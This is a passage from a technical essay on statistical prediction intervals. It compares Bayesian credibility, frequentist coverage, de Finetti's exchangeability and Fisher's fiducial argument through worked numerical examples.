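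In *Confidence, credibility and prediction*, Aitkin and Liu (2018) worked this out for ten normal measurements and the usual flat prior on μ and log σ, which again gives the chemist an interval of 40.5 to 59.5. In 10,000 draws from the posterior, the content of the interval had a mean of 0.951, a median of 0.972 and a central 95 percent range of 0.782 to 0.999. With 100 measurements, the range narrowed to 0.912 to 0.977. Aitkin and Liu object that a predictive probability is only a one-number summary of this distribution, and that Bayesians who criticise such summaries for parameters should not accept them for predictions. The objection has little force for a single forecast, because a person's credence in one event is the probability-weighted average of the chances they consider possible. But a laboratory that will apply the same limits to a thousand results has good reason to look at the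 whole distribution.

### Coverage of the interval x/2 ± 2.40

A frequentist will ask how often the laboratory's method succeeds. For a given θ, the difference Y − X/2 is normal with mean θ/2 and variance 1 + 1/4, so

$$\text{coverage}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.40-\theta/2}{\sqrt{1.25}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2.40-\theta/2}{\sqrt{1.25}}\right).$$

| Bias θ | Coverage of x/2 ± 2.40 | Coverage of x ± 2.77 |
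|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 89% | 95% |
| 3 | 79% | 95% |
| 4 | 64% | 95% |

The interval's coverage is slightly above the stated 95 percent when the bias is small and far below it when the bias is large. But the laboratory's prior assigns only about 5 percent probability to biases beyond 2 in either direction, and about 1 in 16,000 to biases beyond 4. Averaged over this prior, the coverage is exactly 95 percent.

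The proof works for any model and any prior that is a genuine probability distribution. Write I(x) for the interval computed from x, and let θ, X and Y all be random, with θ drawn from the prior. Averaging the coverage over the prior gives the overall probability that Y falls in I(X). The same probability can be worked out in a different order, by first fixing the reading x and then averaging over all possible readings:

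$$\int \text{coverage}(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \;=\; P\big(Y \in I(X)\big) \;=\; \int P\big(Y \in I(x) \mid x\big)\,p(x)\,dx \;=\; \int 0.95\,p(x)\,dx \;=\; 0.95.$$

The third step uses the definition of the Bayesian interval, which contains Y with probability 0.95 given any x. The example confirms this. When θ varies with variance 1, θ/2 adds 1/4 to the variance of Y − X/2, bringing it to 1.5. The 2.40 in the interval is 1.96 times the square root of 1.5.

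This assures the maker, or anyone who tests many of its instruments, that 95 percent of the intervals will contain the next reading. The Bayesian method is better for these users because x ± 2.77 has the same success rate but is 15 percent wider than the Bayesian interval. But if the owner of an instrument with a bias of 4 repeats the whole procedure on that instrument, using one reading each time, 36 percent of the intervals will miss the next reading.

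The result also depends on the records being right. If the biases really have a standard deviation of 2, the average coverage of x/2 ± 2.40 drops to 89 percent. When no records exist and the prior expresses only the laboratory's opinion, the proof still holds, but it is only about the consistency of the laboratory's opinions. It shows that before taking a reading, the laboratory should expect its interval to succeed with probability 0.95.

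### What a Bayesian may claim

A Bayesian with a reading of 3 may say that the next reading lies between −0.90 and 3.90 with probability 0.95. This statement is about this particular reading and range, which is usually what users of prediction intervals want. The probability depends on the prior and the model, so the user should state them too.

Anyone who accepts the statement is also committed to certain bets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a credence is the price of a contract that pays one unit of money if the event happens. With a credence of 0.95, the laboratory should be willing to stake 19 to win 1 on the interval. According to the Dutch book argument, such prices must obey the rules of probability because prices that break them can guarantee a loss. For example, someone who paid 0.95 for a contract on a hit and 0.10 for a contract on a miss would spend 1.05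 and receive exactly 1 whatever happened. Following the rules does not, however, protect the laboratory against better-informed opponents. If a rival knows that the bias is 4 and sells the laboratory a contract on each new interval at 0.95, the rival gains 0.31 per contract on average.

A user can also base decisions on the predictive distribution. Suppose a reading above 3.5 would ruin a run worth 1,000 euros, and recalibrating the instrument first would cost 100 euros. After a reading of 3, the next reading exceeds 3.5 with probability 0.051. The expected loss without recalibration is therefore 51 euros, so the laboratory should proceed without recalibrating. The interval x ± 2.77 and its coverage do not provide a probability for this calculation.

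When the second reading arrives, the laboratory uses its current posterior as the new prior. If the reading is 1, the posterior for θ moves from mean 1.5 and variance 1/2 to mean 4/3 and variance 1/3, and the interval for a third reading is −0.93 to 3.60. Updating the original prior with both readings at once gives the same answer. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) includes a short proof that updating in two steps always agrees with updating in one, provided the new observation is independent of the earlier ones given the parameters.

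### The dispute over priors

All of this requires a prior and a model that the user accepts. Suppose a second laboratory has no records and gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100. After the same reading of 3, its 95 percent interval is 0.21 to 5.74, and it gives the first laboratory's interval a probability of only 0.74. It puts the probability of a reading above 3.5 at 0.35, which makes the expected loss 354 euros, so it recalibrates. Both laboratories reasoned correctly from the same data and the same model of the readings.

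Critics say this makes the 95 percent arbitrary. Deliu and Liseo report the complaint that Bayesian intervals easily cover too little or too much unless the model is right, which users can rarely ensure, and that a strong prior makes this worse. They describe probability claims for intervals without frequentist validity as "a form of misrepresentation" that can damage public trust. This matters most in regulated clinical trials, where even Bayesian designs must control their frequentist error rates.

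Subjective Bayesians accept that people with different priors reach different answers. They think anyone may hold any credences that obey the rules of probability, and that a prior is right for the person who holds it. They can add that frequentists also make a judgement when they choose the normal model, and that stating a prior openly lets others replace it with their own. More data also reduce the disagreement. Aitkin and Liu discuss an experiment with 3 successes in 10 trials. Under a uniform prior on the chance of success p, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 4/12, or 0.333. Under another prior they mention, which favours values of p near one half, it is 0.375. With 300 successes in 1,000 trials, the two probabilities would be 0.300 and 0.301. Similarly, if the first laboratory based its interval on ten readings instead of one, the coverage at θ = 4 would rise from 64 to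 94 percent.

Objective Bayesians want the prior to come from a rule, so that two users with the same data and model get the same interval. One old rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal possibilities equal credence. The reference school, whose position Aitkin and Liu describe, looks for priors that add as little information as possible, then treats an informative prior as a variation on that default analysis. The principle of indifference gives different results depending on the choice of scale. A uniform prior on p gives the values below one half a probability of 1/2, but a uniform prior on p² gives them only 1/4. Indifference also produces precise forecasts from ignorance. With a uniform prior and no data, the probability of exactly 3 successes in the first 10 trials is 1/11, which Aitkin and Liu call very strange. They explain that 1/11 is the mean of the binomial probabilities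 over all values of p, and that it depends entirely on the choice of prior. A default prior that is flat over an infinite line is not a probability distribution, so the proof about average coverage does not apply to it.

Some Bayesians also want their intervals to have good frequentist coverage. Aitkin and Liu cite Donald Rubin, who argued in 1984 that 95 percent Bayesian intervals should have coverage near 95 percent in repeated sampling. Others choose priors that reproduce frequentist coverage, or adjust the finished interval by conformal prediction. Aitkin and Liu see no need for this. They consider credibility more important than coverage, and think frequentists should check that their intervals have enough of it.

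The replies about priors do not help with a wrong model. If the readings really have a standard deviation of 2 and the model sets it at 1, more data will make the estimate of θ more precise, but the interval will approach θ ± 1.96, which contains only 67 percent of readings. A Bayesian can give the standard deviation its own prior, as the chemist does, but the enlarged model may also be wrong. The probability 0.95 is always conditional on the model, so users have to check the model against data by other means.

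### De Finetti and the probability of observables

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and actuary, held that people should assign probabilities to events they can observe, such as the next reading, and that a parameter is only a device for predicting future observations from past ones. Seymour Geisser, quoted by Tian and colleagues, called this position the "completely observabilistic view". Its founding text is de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), a paper in French. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, cite the opinion that it was the first major event in the rebirth of Bayesian statistics, although de Finetti still described his work as a heresy in 1976.

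The laboratory's interval can be derived without the parameter θ. Before any reading is taken, X and Y each have mean 0 and variance 2, of which 1 comes from the bias and 1 from the error. They share the bias, so their correlation is 1/2. A forecaster who started from these beliefs about the two readings could apply the standard formula for a pair of normal variables. Given x, Y then has mean x/2 and variance 2 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.5, so the interval is again x/2 ± 2.40.

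The correlation is essential because, as Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, a forecaster who treated the readings as fully independent could learn nothing about one from another. De Finetti replaced independence with exchangeability, the judgement that every ordering of the same results is equally probable. This judgement describes the forecaster's information and makes no claim about a physical mechanism. In Fortini and Petrone's example, someone draws balls at random from an urn of unknown composition, replacing each ball before the next draw. Nobody chose the composition at random, but a forecaster who considers the order of the draws uninformative will assign the same probabilities as if someone had.

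De Finetti's representation theorem makes this precise. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The forecaster assigns the same probabilities as a person who thinks someone picked a coin from a collection of differently weighted coins and tossed it repeatedly. The coin's weighting corresponds to the parameter and equals the long-run frequency of successes. The make-up of the collection is the prior, and the theorem shows that only one prior fits a given set of beliefs.

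The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that the theorem requires an infinite sequence. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and both are drawn without replacement, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colours can never match. No mixture of coins can reproduce this, because any coin can land the same way twice.

According to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), coherent prediction of an exchangeable sequence is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution, given the usual axiom of countable additivity. A forecaster who judges an infinite sequence of readings exchangeable and makes coherent predictions therefore has a prior, even if they never wrote one down. This answers the complaint that priors are optional, but it does not show which prior to hold or that anyone must judge the readings exchangeable.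 *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) notes that de Finetti did not regard exchangeability as a requirement of rationality.

Bayesian predictions are also linked to frequencies. Fortini and Petrone give the result that, for exchangeable observations, the predictive distribution and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit with probability one. This probability is calculated under the forecaster's own model, so a forecaster whose prior rules out the true frequency can be certain of convergence even though the predictions never converge to that frequency.

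### The next observation and the ones after it

Two forecasters can agree on the predictive distribution for the next reading and still disagree about later ones. Suppose the laboratory and a second forecaster both expect the next reading to be normal with mean 1.5 and variance 1.5, so they report the same interval, −0.90 to 3.90. The laboratory attributes 1 of the variance to reading error and 0.5 to its uncertainty about the bias. The second forecaster is certain that the bias is 1.5 and attributes all the variance to reading error. For the average of the next 100 readings, the laboratory gives a 95 percent interval of 0.10 to 2.90, and the second forecaster gives 1.26 to 1.74. The laboratory's interval is wider because reading errors tend to average out over 100 readings, while a mistake about the bias affects every reading.

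Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Predictive Coherence and the Moment Hierarchy*, study this gap for success-or-failure trials. They compare a uniform prior for the chance of success with one that favours middle values. Both give a failure probability of 1/2 on the first trial, but the probability of two failures in a row is 1/3 under the uniform prior and 3/10 under the other. A forecaster certain that the chance is 1/2 would give 1/4. The probability of two failures is the square of the probability of one, plus the variance of the forecaster's distribution for the chance of success. That variance is 1/12 for the uniform prior and 1/20 for the other. The probabilities of longer runs depend on further features of the distribution. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that fixing the probabilities of runs of every length requires fixing the whole posterior.

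Ignoring this can cause large errors in small samples. After 2 successes in 5 trials, one standard default prior gives the next trial a failure probability of 7/12. A plug-in forecaster who raises 7/12 to the fourth power gets 0.116 for four failures in a row, while the Bayesian answer is 0.186. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials. Polson and Zantedeschi also state that the Bayesian forecast beats the plug-in one for every true chance of success, but their proof supports this only on average over the prior. For example, if a fair coin has not yet been tossed, the plug-in forecast correctly gives two failures a probability of 1/4, while the Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior gives 1/3.

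Today's forecast is thus compatible with more than one set of beliefs about later observations. If the forecaster also states how this one-step forecast will change after every possible sequence of results, these rules determine a single joint distribution for all observations, by a theorem that Fortini and Petrone cite. The observations are exchangeable if, at every stage, the forecast does not depend on the order of past results and the probabilities for the next two observations stay the same when the two swap places.

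The first condition is easy to break. For example, a forecaster might start with a success probability of 1/2 and move it a third of the way toward 1 after each success and toward 0 after each failure. A success followed by a failure then gives 4/9, while a failure followed by a success gives 5/9. A Bayesian with a uniform prior makes the same forecasts for the first two trials, but then takes a smaller step and forecasts 1/2 for the third trial in either order.

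A recent line of research leaves out the prior and the model and starts from a forecasting algorithm. As Battiston and Cappello (2025) describe in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, the statistician uses the algorithm's one-step forecasts to simulate a long future, adds it to the real data, computes an estimate from the whole series, and repeats this many times. If the forecasts come from an exchangeable sequence, the distribution of the estimates approaches the ordinary Bayesian posterior as the simulated futures grow longer. But according to *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), it is hard to construct forecasts that guarantee exchangeability outside well-known cases.

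Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions. One is that, at any moment, all future observations have the same distribution given the past. The forecaster with the fixed steps satisfies this, even though the order of results affects the forecasts. Battiston and Cappello relax the condition further by letting the forecasts for the next observation and the one after it differ, as long as the differences have a finite expected sum over the whole sequence. They prove that such a sequence behaves more and more like an exchangeable one as it grows, and show that the result covers forecasts from kernel estimators, which smooth the past data, and from a version of the random forest algorithm. But the agreement with Bayesian updating holds only in the limit. With ten observations, such an algorithm can supply an interval for the eleventh, but its results may still depend on the order of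 the first ten.

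## The fiducial reading: probability without a prior

On the fiducial reading, the chemist can say without a prior that the eleventh measurement lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95. Fisher wanted to make statements like a Bayesian's without using priors that lacked evidence. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, traces part of this motive to a quarrel with the statistician Karl Pearson. In 1917, Pearson and several associates reworked Fisher's analysis of correlation with a prior they chose themselves. Fisher complained that their calculation turned a sample correlation of 0.600 into an estimate of 0.462, only 0.002 above the value their prior made most probable. In 1930, he published a method that he believed avoided the need for priors.

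### Solving the pivot for the next measurement

Fisher's first fiducial arguments concerned parameters. Section II of his 1935 paper applies the method to one future observation, x. With the chemist's numbers, the argument has four steps.

1. Form the pivot that contains x and otherwise only known quantities:

$$t=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}=\frac{x-50}{4.195}.$$

2. This t follows Student's distribution with 9 degrees of freedom for every μ and σ, so a table gives the probability that t exceeds any chosen value t₁.
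3. Solve for x. The inequality t > t₁ holds exactly when x > 50 + 4.195t₁, so Fisher gives both inequalities the same probability.
4. Repeat this for every t₁. Since t exceeds 1.383 with probability 0.10, x exceeds 55.8 with probability 0.10. Since t exceeds 2.262 with probability 0.025, x exceeds 59.5 with probability 0.025, and by symmetry it falls below 40.5 with the same probability.

All these statements together make up the fiducial distribution of x, and the range from 40.5 to 59.5 contains 95 percent of it.

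Fisher remarked that in "inverse probability", the older name for Bayesian inference, a forecaster has to find a joint distribution for the parameters before predicting. The fiducial argument solves the prediction problem directly, because μ and σ cancel in step 1. He also remarked that the distribution was now that of an observation. Every school agrees that a future measurement has a probability distribution, but under the model it is a normal curve with the unknown μ and σ, while Fisher's is a t curve calculated from 50 and 4.

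Fisher then worked from predictions to parameters, the reverse of the Bayesian order. Suppose the chemist will take n′ more measurements and wants a range for their mean. The difference between the two sample means has variance σ²(1/n + 1/n′), so dividing it by s√(1/n + 1/n′) gives another pivot with the same t distribution. The 95 percent interval is 50 ± 2.262 × 4 × √(1/10 + 1/n′).

| Further measurements | 95% interval for their mean |
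|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 to 59.5 |
| 10 | 46.0 to 54.0 |
| 100 | 47.0 to 53.0 |
| Without limit | 47.1 to 52.9 |

As n′ grows, the mean of the new sample approaches μ, and the prediction interval becomes the usual interval for μ. Fisher took this limit for the mean and standard deviation of the second sample jointly. In the limit, 9s²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, so σ lies between 2.75 and 7.30 with fiducial probability 0.95. For any given σ, μ has a normal fiducial distribution with mean 50 and variance σ²/10. Fisher considered the distribution of the later sample the essential information and thought people traditionally sought the parameters only for its sake. De Finetti took a similar view of parameters but kept the prior.

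Fisher treated the joint distribution of μ and σ as an ordinary probability distribution that could be used to derive the distribution of any function of them. Buehler (1979), in *Fiducial Inference*, lists cases where this fails. In one, a single reading x comes from a normal population with unknown mean μ and variance 1, so the fiducial distribution of μ is normal with mean x and variance 1. Whatever x is, this distribution yields a positive number that μ² exceeds with probability 0.95, but if μ is 0, μ² never exceeds that number.

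*Conformal predictive distributions* (Vovk, 2020) divides Fisher's fiducial work into inference about parameters, which many regard as his greatest blunder, and inference about future observations, which is much less controversial.

### From all samples to the observed one

In 1935, Fisher described a fiducial distribution as "true of the aggregate of all samples without selection". He added that although the distribution contained x̄ and s, it did not apply to any special selection of their values. On this account, the chemist's 95 percent is the method's coverage over all possible samples of ten, not specifically those with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4. Zabell finds Fisher's original argument largely indistinguishable from Neyman's.

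Fisher had said the same in 1930 with an example about correlation. If four pairs of observations have a sample correlation of 0.99, the fiducial probability that the population correlation is below 0.765 is 5 percent. Fisher explained that the population correlation could be that low only if the sample correlation had exceeded its own 95 percent point, which happens once in 20 trials. He wrote that the probability was 1 in 20 "in this sense".

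Fisher's position began to shift after the statistician Maurice Bartlett criticised his method for comparing the means of two populations with unequal variances. In 1936, Bartlett showed that the method did not have its stated error rate in repeated samples from the same two populations. Fisher answered in 1939 that an inference from one pair of samples could not depend on where other, unobserved samples might have come from. He thereby abandoned the aggregate of all samples. Yet in 1940 he told the mathematician Maurice Fréchet that fiducial probability did not treat the observed statistic as fixed. He also wrote that he had "never attempted anything so foolish" as to get a statement equivalent to a Bayesian one without Bayes's axiom.

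In 1955, Fisher took the general statement that the limits x̄ ± ts contain μ with probability 0.95, inserted observed values to get the limits 92.99 and 93.01, and said that anyone who rejected the resulting numerical statement violated deductive logic. He never used the argument again. Zabell's *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022) gives a simple kind of counterexample. Suppose X is 1 or 4 with equal probability, and Y is independently 2 or 3 with equal probability. Y exceeds X with probability 1/2, but once X is observed, that probability becomes 1 if X is 1 and 0 if X is 4. Inserting an observed value can therefore change a probability.

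In his 1956 book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, Fisher conceded that the step from the general statement to the particular sample "certainly deserves to be examined". He also withdrew his old view that fiducial and Bayesian probabilities differ in meaning, and now took both to apply to the sample actually observed. Zabell found a trace of this change in Fisher's textbook *The Design of Experiments*. The 1953 edition still described the two kinds of statement as having different logical "content", which the 1960 edition changed to "basis".

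Before the data arrive, the pivot has the same distribution for every value of the parameters. Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, identifies the disputed step as Fisher's assumption that the pivot keeps this distribution after the data arrive. Once the chemist has the data, t is (x − 50)/4.195. The true probability that t lies between −2.262 and 2.262 is the content of the interval, which is 0.84 if μ is 53 and σ is 6, but the chemist does not know μ and σ. Fisher still had to explain why someone in that position should keep using Student's distribution after seeing the sample mean of 50 and standard deviation of 4.

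Buehler defends probabilities for settled facts by comparing them to a coin that has already landed. Until someone looks at the coin, heads still has probability 1/2 for any practical decision. This answers Neyman's objection that an unknown constant has no probability except 0 or 1, and it applies equally to a result in a sealed envelope. But the chemist has seen x̄ and s, which are both part of the pivot, while the person with the coin has seen nothing that bears on how it landed.

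Buehler also offers a frequency picture, which the chemist can adapt. Over many experiments with different solutions, the chemist computes t for each new measurement, multiplies it by 4.195 and marks the result on a scale centred on 50. The marks form the fiducial distribution, and 95 percent of them lie between 40.5 and 59.5. But each mark comes from an experiment with a different mean and standard deviation. To read the picture as a probability for this sample, the chemist has to assume that the interval succeeds as often in experiments with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 as in the rest. Fisher argued, without proof, that a person with no prior knowledge who used all the information in the sample could not find a recognisable subset, meaning a class of cases that can be identified from the data and has a different success rate.

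### Fisher's conditions

Fisher never allowed every pivot to produce a fiducial distribution. Over the years, he stated four main conditions.

The data must be continuous. With whole-number counts, the argument gives inequalities instead of exact probabilities. In another 1935 paper, Fisher suggested adding a random number to a count to make its distribution continuous. Vovk thinks the continuity condition may also have contributed to Fisher's rejection of an argument by Jeffreys about where a third observation falls relative to the first two.

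The statistics in the pivot must be sufficient, meaning that they keep all the information in the sample about the parameters. Suppose the chemist uses only the first five measurements, which have a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 4.18. They give a valid pivot with 4 degrees of freedom and a 95 percent interval from 36.3 to 61.7. This pivot gives the range from 40.5 to 59.5 a probability of only 0.89, while the pivot from all ten measurements gives it 0.95. A frequentist can accept both figures because they describe two methods, but Fisher wanted a single probability for this range. His own example compared s with an estimate of spread based on absolute deviations. He said that using the weaker estimate amounted to throwing away part of the data and treating the rest as the whole. In 1934 he told Neyman that statements based on weaker estimates were true, as long as people understood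 that they were "not … the whole truth".

The pivot must also either always increase or always decrease as the unknown quantity increases. Fisher stated this condition for parameters in a 1962 letter to George Barnard, and it is just as necessary for predictions. The square of t is also a pivot, and it is below 5.12 with probability 0.95, which gives the same range, 40.5 to 59.5. But large values of t² can come from results on either side of 50, so this pivot does not determine the probability of a result above 59.5 or a complete distribution.

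Finally, the user must have no prior knowledge of the parameters, a condition Fisher added in 1956. For the laboratory whose instrument gave a reading of 3, the pivot gives a probability of 0.95 that the next reading will be between 0.23 and 5.77, while the maker's records lead to a Bayesian interval from −0.90 to 3.90. In 1930, Fisher could have accepted both intervals, because he thought the two probabilities had different meanings. He later interpreted both as the probability for this particular case, so he had to choose between them, and he allowed the fiducial argument only when nothing like the maker's records existed.

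If all four conditions hold, Fisher's chemist may say that the eleventh measurement lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95. The last condition is hard to meet. Dawid calls it vague and notes that it excludes much more than formal priors. Applied strictly, it excludes most working scientists, because they have prior knowledge even if they have no distribution to express it. For example, a chemist may know from years of work that σ is usually close to 6.

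Dawid adds a requirement that the data be uninformative about the pivot. Fisher only hinted at this requirement, and the philosopher Ian Hacking made it precise in 1965. With one parameter, Hacking's version holds only if, after some change of scale, varying the parameter simply shifts the data along a line.

### Waiting times and verifiable predictions

Fisher also predicts waiting times in his 1956 book. Suppose a physicist records clicks from a radioactive source. The waits between clicks are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an unknown rate θ per minute. The first five waits add up to 20 minutes, and the physicist wants a range for the total of the next five.

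1. Write X₁ for the first total. For every θ, 2θX₁ follows the chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, two for each wait. It is therefore a pivot.
2. Insert the observed 20 and solve for θ. This gives θ = V₁/40, where V₁ has that chi-squared distribution, and so a fiducial distribution for the rate with a mean of 0.25 clicks per minute.
3. Write X₂ for the next total. Then 2θX₂ = V₂, where V₂ is an independent variable with the same chi-squared distribution. Substituting for θ gives X₂ = 20V₂/V₁.
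4. The ratio V₂/V₁ follows the F distribution with 10 and 10 degrees of freedom, which lies between 0.269 and 3.717 with probability 0.95. The next total therefore lies between 5.4 and 74.3 minutes with fiducial probability 0.95.

After a first total of 20 minutes, the fiducial distribution of the second total, x, has the density

$$f(x)=630\times\frac{20^5\,x^4}{(20+x)^{10}}.$$

This derivation goes through the parameter, but the physicist could also have solved directly for X₂, using Fisher's 1935 approach, because the ratio X₂/X₁ is itself a pivot.

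For sums of ten waits, the probability that the second total is less than twice the first is 0.935. *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* mistakenly prints 0.855 because it gives the F distribution one degree of freedom per wait instead of two.

Fisher wrote that such predictions are "verifiable by subsequent observations" as precisely as anyone requires. The physicist could try to verify the 0.855 in three ways.

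One check is to collect many pairs of totals, with a fresh X₁ and a fresh X₂ each time, and count how often X₂ is less than twice X₁. The share will approach 85.5 percent, even if each pair comes from a different source with its own rate. This confirms the method's coverage and tests whether the waits are exponential. Fisher made this claim about the share in 1935, and Neyman would have accepted it.

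The physicist could instead keep the first total of 20 minutes and observe many second totals from the same source. The share of second totals below 40 minutes would approach a value that depends on the true rate.

| True rate per minute | Share of second totals below 40 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 71% |
| 0.20 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.30 | 99% |

None of these rates is implausible after a first total of 20, and only one particular rate would produce 85.5 percent.

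The physicist could also search a large archive for pairs whose first total was 20 minutes and see how often the second was below 40. This comes closest to the claim Fisher made in 1956, which was about the observed total. But the share depends on the sources in the archive. It is 71 percent if they all have a rate of 0.15 and 97 percent if they all have a rate of 0.25. To predict the share, the physicist would need to know how common each rate is, which amounts to having a prior, so only the 1935 claim can be verified without a prior.

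Fisher called fiducial probabilities in general "verifiable". The statistician John Tukey asked how that word could apply to Fisher's comparison of two means with unequal variances, which does not achieve its stated success rate. Fisher pointed to the two t statistics in the calculation, each of which has a distribution that one can check. But checking those distributions does not verify the probability obtained by combining the two statistics.

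### Lindley's two observations

In 1956, Fisher held that fiducial probability was the same kind of probability that Bayes had used. In one of his examples, he used a fiducial distribution as the prior for further data. If this is valid, the order in which a person uses two independent observations should not matter. Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian, published a case in which the order changes the result.

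Lindley's observations are positive numbers with the density

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\frac{\theta^2}{\theta+1}\,(x+1)\,e^{-\theta x}.$$

Given one observation x, Fisher's method differentiates the cumulative distribution with respect to θ. The resulting fiducial density is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\theta x}}{(1+\theta)^2}\,\big[1+(1+\theta)(1+x)\big].$$

Now take this as a prior and apply Bayes's theorem to the second observation, y. The posterior is proportional to

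$$\frac{\theta^3 e^{-\theta(x+y)}}{(1+\theta)^3}\,\big[1+(1+\theta)(1+x)\big].$$

The fraction is symmetric in x and y, but the bracket contains only the first observation. Suppose the two values are 1 and 4. If 1 comes first, the bracket is 3 + 2θ, and if 4 comes first, it is 6 + 5θ. Starting with 4 gives θ = 2 about 4 percent more weight relative to θ = 1 than starting with 1 does. Two people who use the same two values in different orders would therefore get slightly different prediction intervals for a third. Neither order gives the fiducial distribution that comes from using both observations at once.

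The difference is small, but probabilities that obey Bayes's theorem cannot differ at all in this way. Exponential waiting times do not have this problem. One wait x gives a fiducial density proportional to e^(−θx), and updating it with a second wait y gives one proportional to θe^(−θ(x+y)). The result is the same if the physicist reverses the order or uses both waits together. Lindley proved in 1958 when the fiducial distribution of a single parameter agrees with Bayes's theorem. As *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) summarises the result, the fiducial distribution is a posterior for some prior only if changes of scale can turn the problem into one where the parameter only shifts the data. Taking logarithms does this for exponential waits, but no change of scale does it for Lindley's density.

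Fisher (1960), in *On Some Extensions of Bayesian Inference Proposed by Mr. Lindley*, did not dispute the calculation. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, quotes him as charging Lindley with a "failure to recognize the problems to which the method may ...". Fisher's own example had combined continuous decay times with a count, and he read Lindley's criticism as an attack on that example. While thinking about a reply, he became convinced that he had been doing almost exactly what Bayes had done in the eighteenth century.

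Fisher could have argued that two observations of the same kind should go into the pivot together, and that neither should ever be used as a prior for the other. That rule would avoid Lindley's conflict, but it would not explain why a genuine probability distribution cannot serve as a prior. Lindley's density also meets Fisher's conditions, so those conditions were incomplete if the method still doesn't apply. The density is continuous, a lone observation is sufficient for θ, the pivot increases with θ, and no prior knowledge of θ is needed.

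### The revival

Few statisticians used fiducial methods in the decades after Fisher's death in 1962. These methods have since returned, mostly with a more modest interpretation of the 95 percent.

*Fiducial prediction intervals* (Wang, Hannig and Iyer, 2012) gives a method that does not require finding a pivot. It starts from equations for how parameters and random errors produce the data. For the chemist, these are x̄ = μ + σZ/√10 and s = σ√(V/9), where Z is standard normal and V is chi-squared with 9 degrees of freedom. A computer then repeats three steps.

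1. Draw new values of Z and V, insert the observed 50 and 4, and solve for the parameters. This gives σ = 4√(9/V) and μ = 50 − σZ/√10.
2. Draw another standard normal error, Z′, and compute a possible eleventh measurement, μ + σZ′.
3. Store the result.

After many rounds, the middle 95 percent of the stored values runs from 40.5 to 59.5. This matches Fisher's result because each stored value is 50 plus 4.195 times a variable with Student's t distribution.

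There are often more equations than unknowns. Suppose two measurements come from a normal population with unknown mean μ and variance 1. Each equals μ plus its own error, and most pairs of simulated errors would require two different values of μ. The recipe keeps only pairs whose difference matches the observed difference between the measurements. This gives μ a normal distribution centred on the sample mean with variance 1/2. The mean of three future measurements adds a variance of 1/3, so its 95 percent interval is the sample mean ± 1.96√(5/6), or ± 1.79, which is the same as the frequentist interval.

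The recipe is most useful where no exact pivot is available. In one example, engineers had recorded the first breakdown times of 20 machines and wanted a 90 percent lower limit for the time of the last breakdown among five similar machines. Assuming a gamma distribution, a flexible model for positive quantities, Wang and colleagues calculated a limit of 74.4 hours, compared with 71.8 from an earlier Bayesian analysis. The method also works with counts, by choosing at random among the parameter values that fit the data. For a sample of 1,000 circuits with 20 defective, it gave a 95 percent upper bound of 31 defective circuits in the next 1,000, compared with 32 from an existing method.

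Wang and colleagues justify these intervals by how often they succeed. They prove that, under regularity conditions, coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. In simulations with samples of 5, 25 and 125, their 95 percent limits had coverage of 94.7 to 95.7 percent for gamma data and 94.7 to 95.2 percent for the Weibull distribution, a common model for lifetimes. The 95 percent is therefore a frequentist success rate, often only approximate, even though they derive the intervals by a fiducial argument. They also do not insist, as Fisher did, on a unique answer. Hannig's earlier paper *On Generalized Fiducial Inference*, the basis for the recipe, includes examples where the data lead to more than one fiducial distribution.

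Lawless and Fredette get similar results in openly frequentist terms. They define a predictive distribution as a confidence distribution, a collection of one-sided prediction limits at every level. Their method starts with the plug-in distribution and corrects it for the error in the estimated parameters. Suppose 30 exponential waits have a mean of 1 minute. The plug-in method gives an upper 95 percent limit of 3.00 minutes for the next wait, but such limits succeed only 94.2 percent of the time. The corrected distribution is

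$$P(Y\le y)=1-\left(1+\frac{y}{30}\right)^{-30},$$

which puts the limit at 3.15 minutes and has exact coverage. Fisher's argument and the recipe of Wang and colleagues both lead to this same formula. For Lawless and Fredette, it means that limits computed this way succeed 95 percent of the time. It does not give this particular wait a probability of 0.95 of being below 3.15 minutes.

Vovk calls his own predictions fiducial but likewise judges them by calibration. Over many forecasts, the predictive probabilities of falling below the value that occurs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fisher's pivot ensures this. A stricter standard would require the same even spread among cases with the same past data. Vovk points out that forecasters can meet it only if they fully know the mechanism behind the data, as under Bayesian assumptions.

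Vovk describes an intermediate result by Peter McCullagh for linear regression, in which predictions remain calibrated even after conditioning on most features of the past data. In the chemist's problem, those features include the relative spacing of the ten measurements but not their location or scale. Among samples with the same relative spacing as the chemist's, 95 percent of the intervals still contain the next measurement. The 95 percent therefore refers to a narrower class of samples than in 1935, but not specifically to samples with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4.

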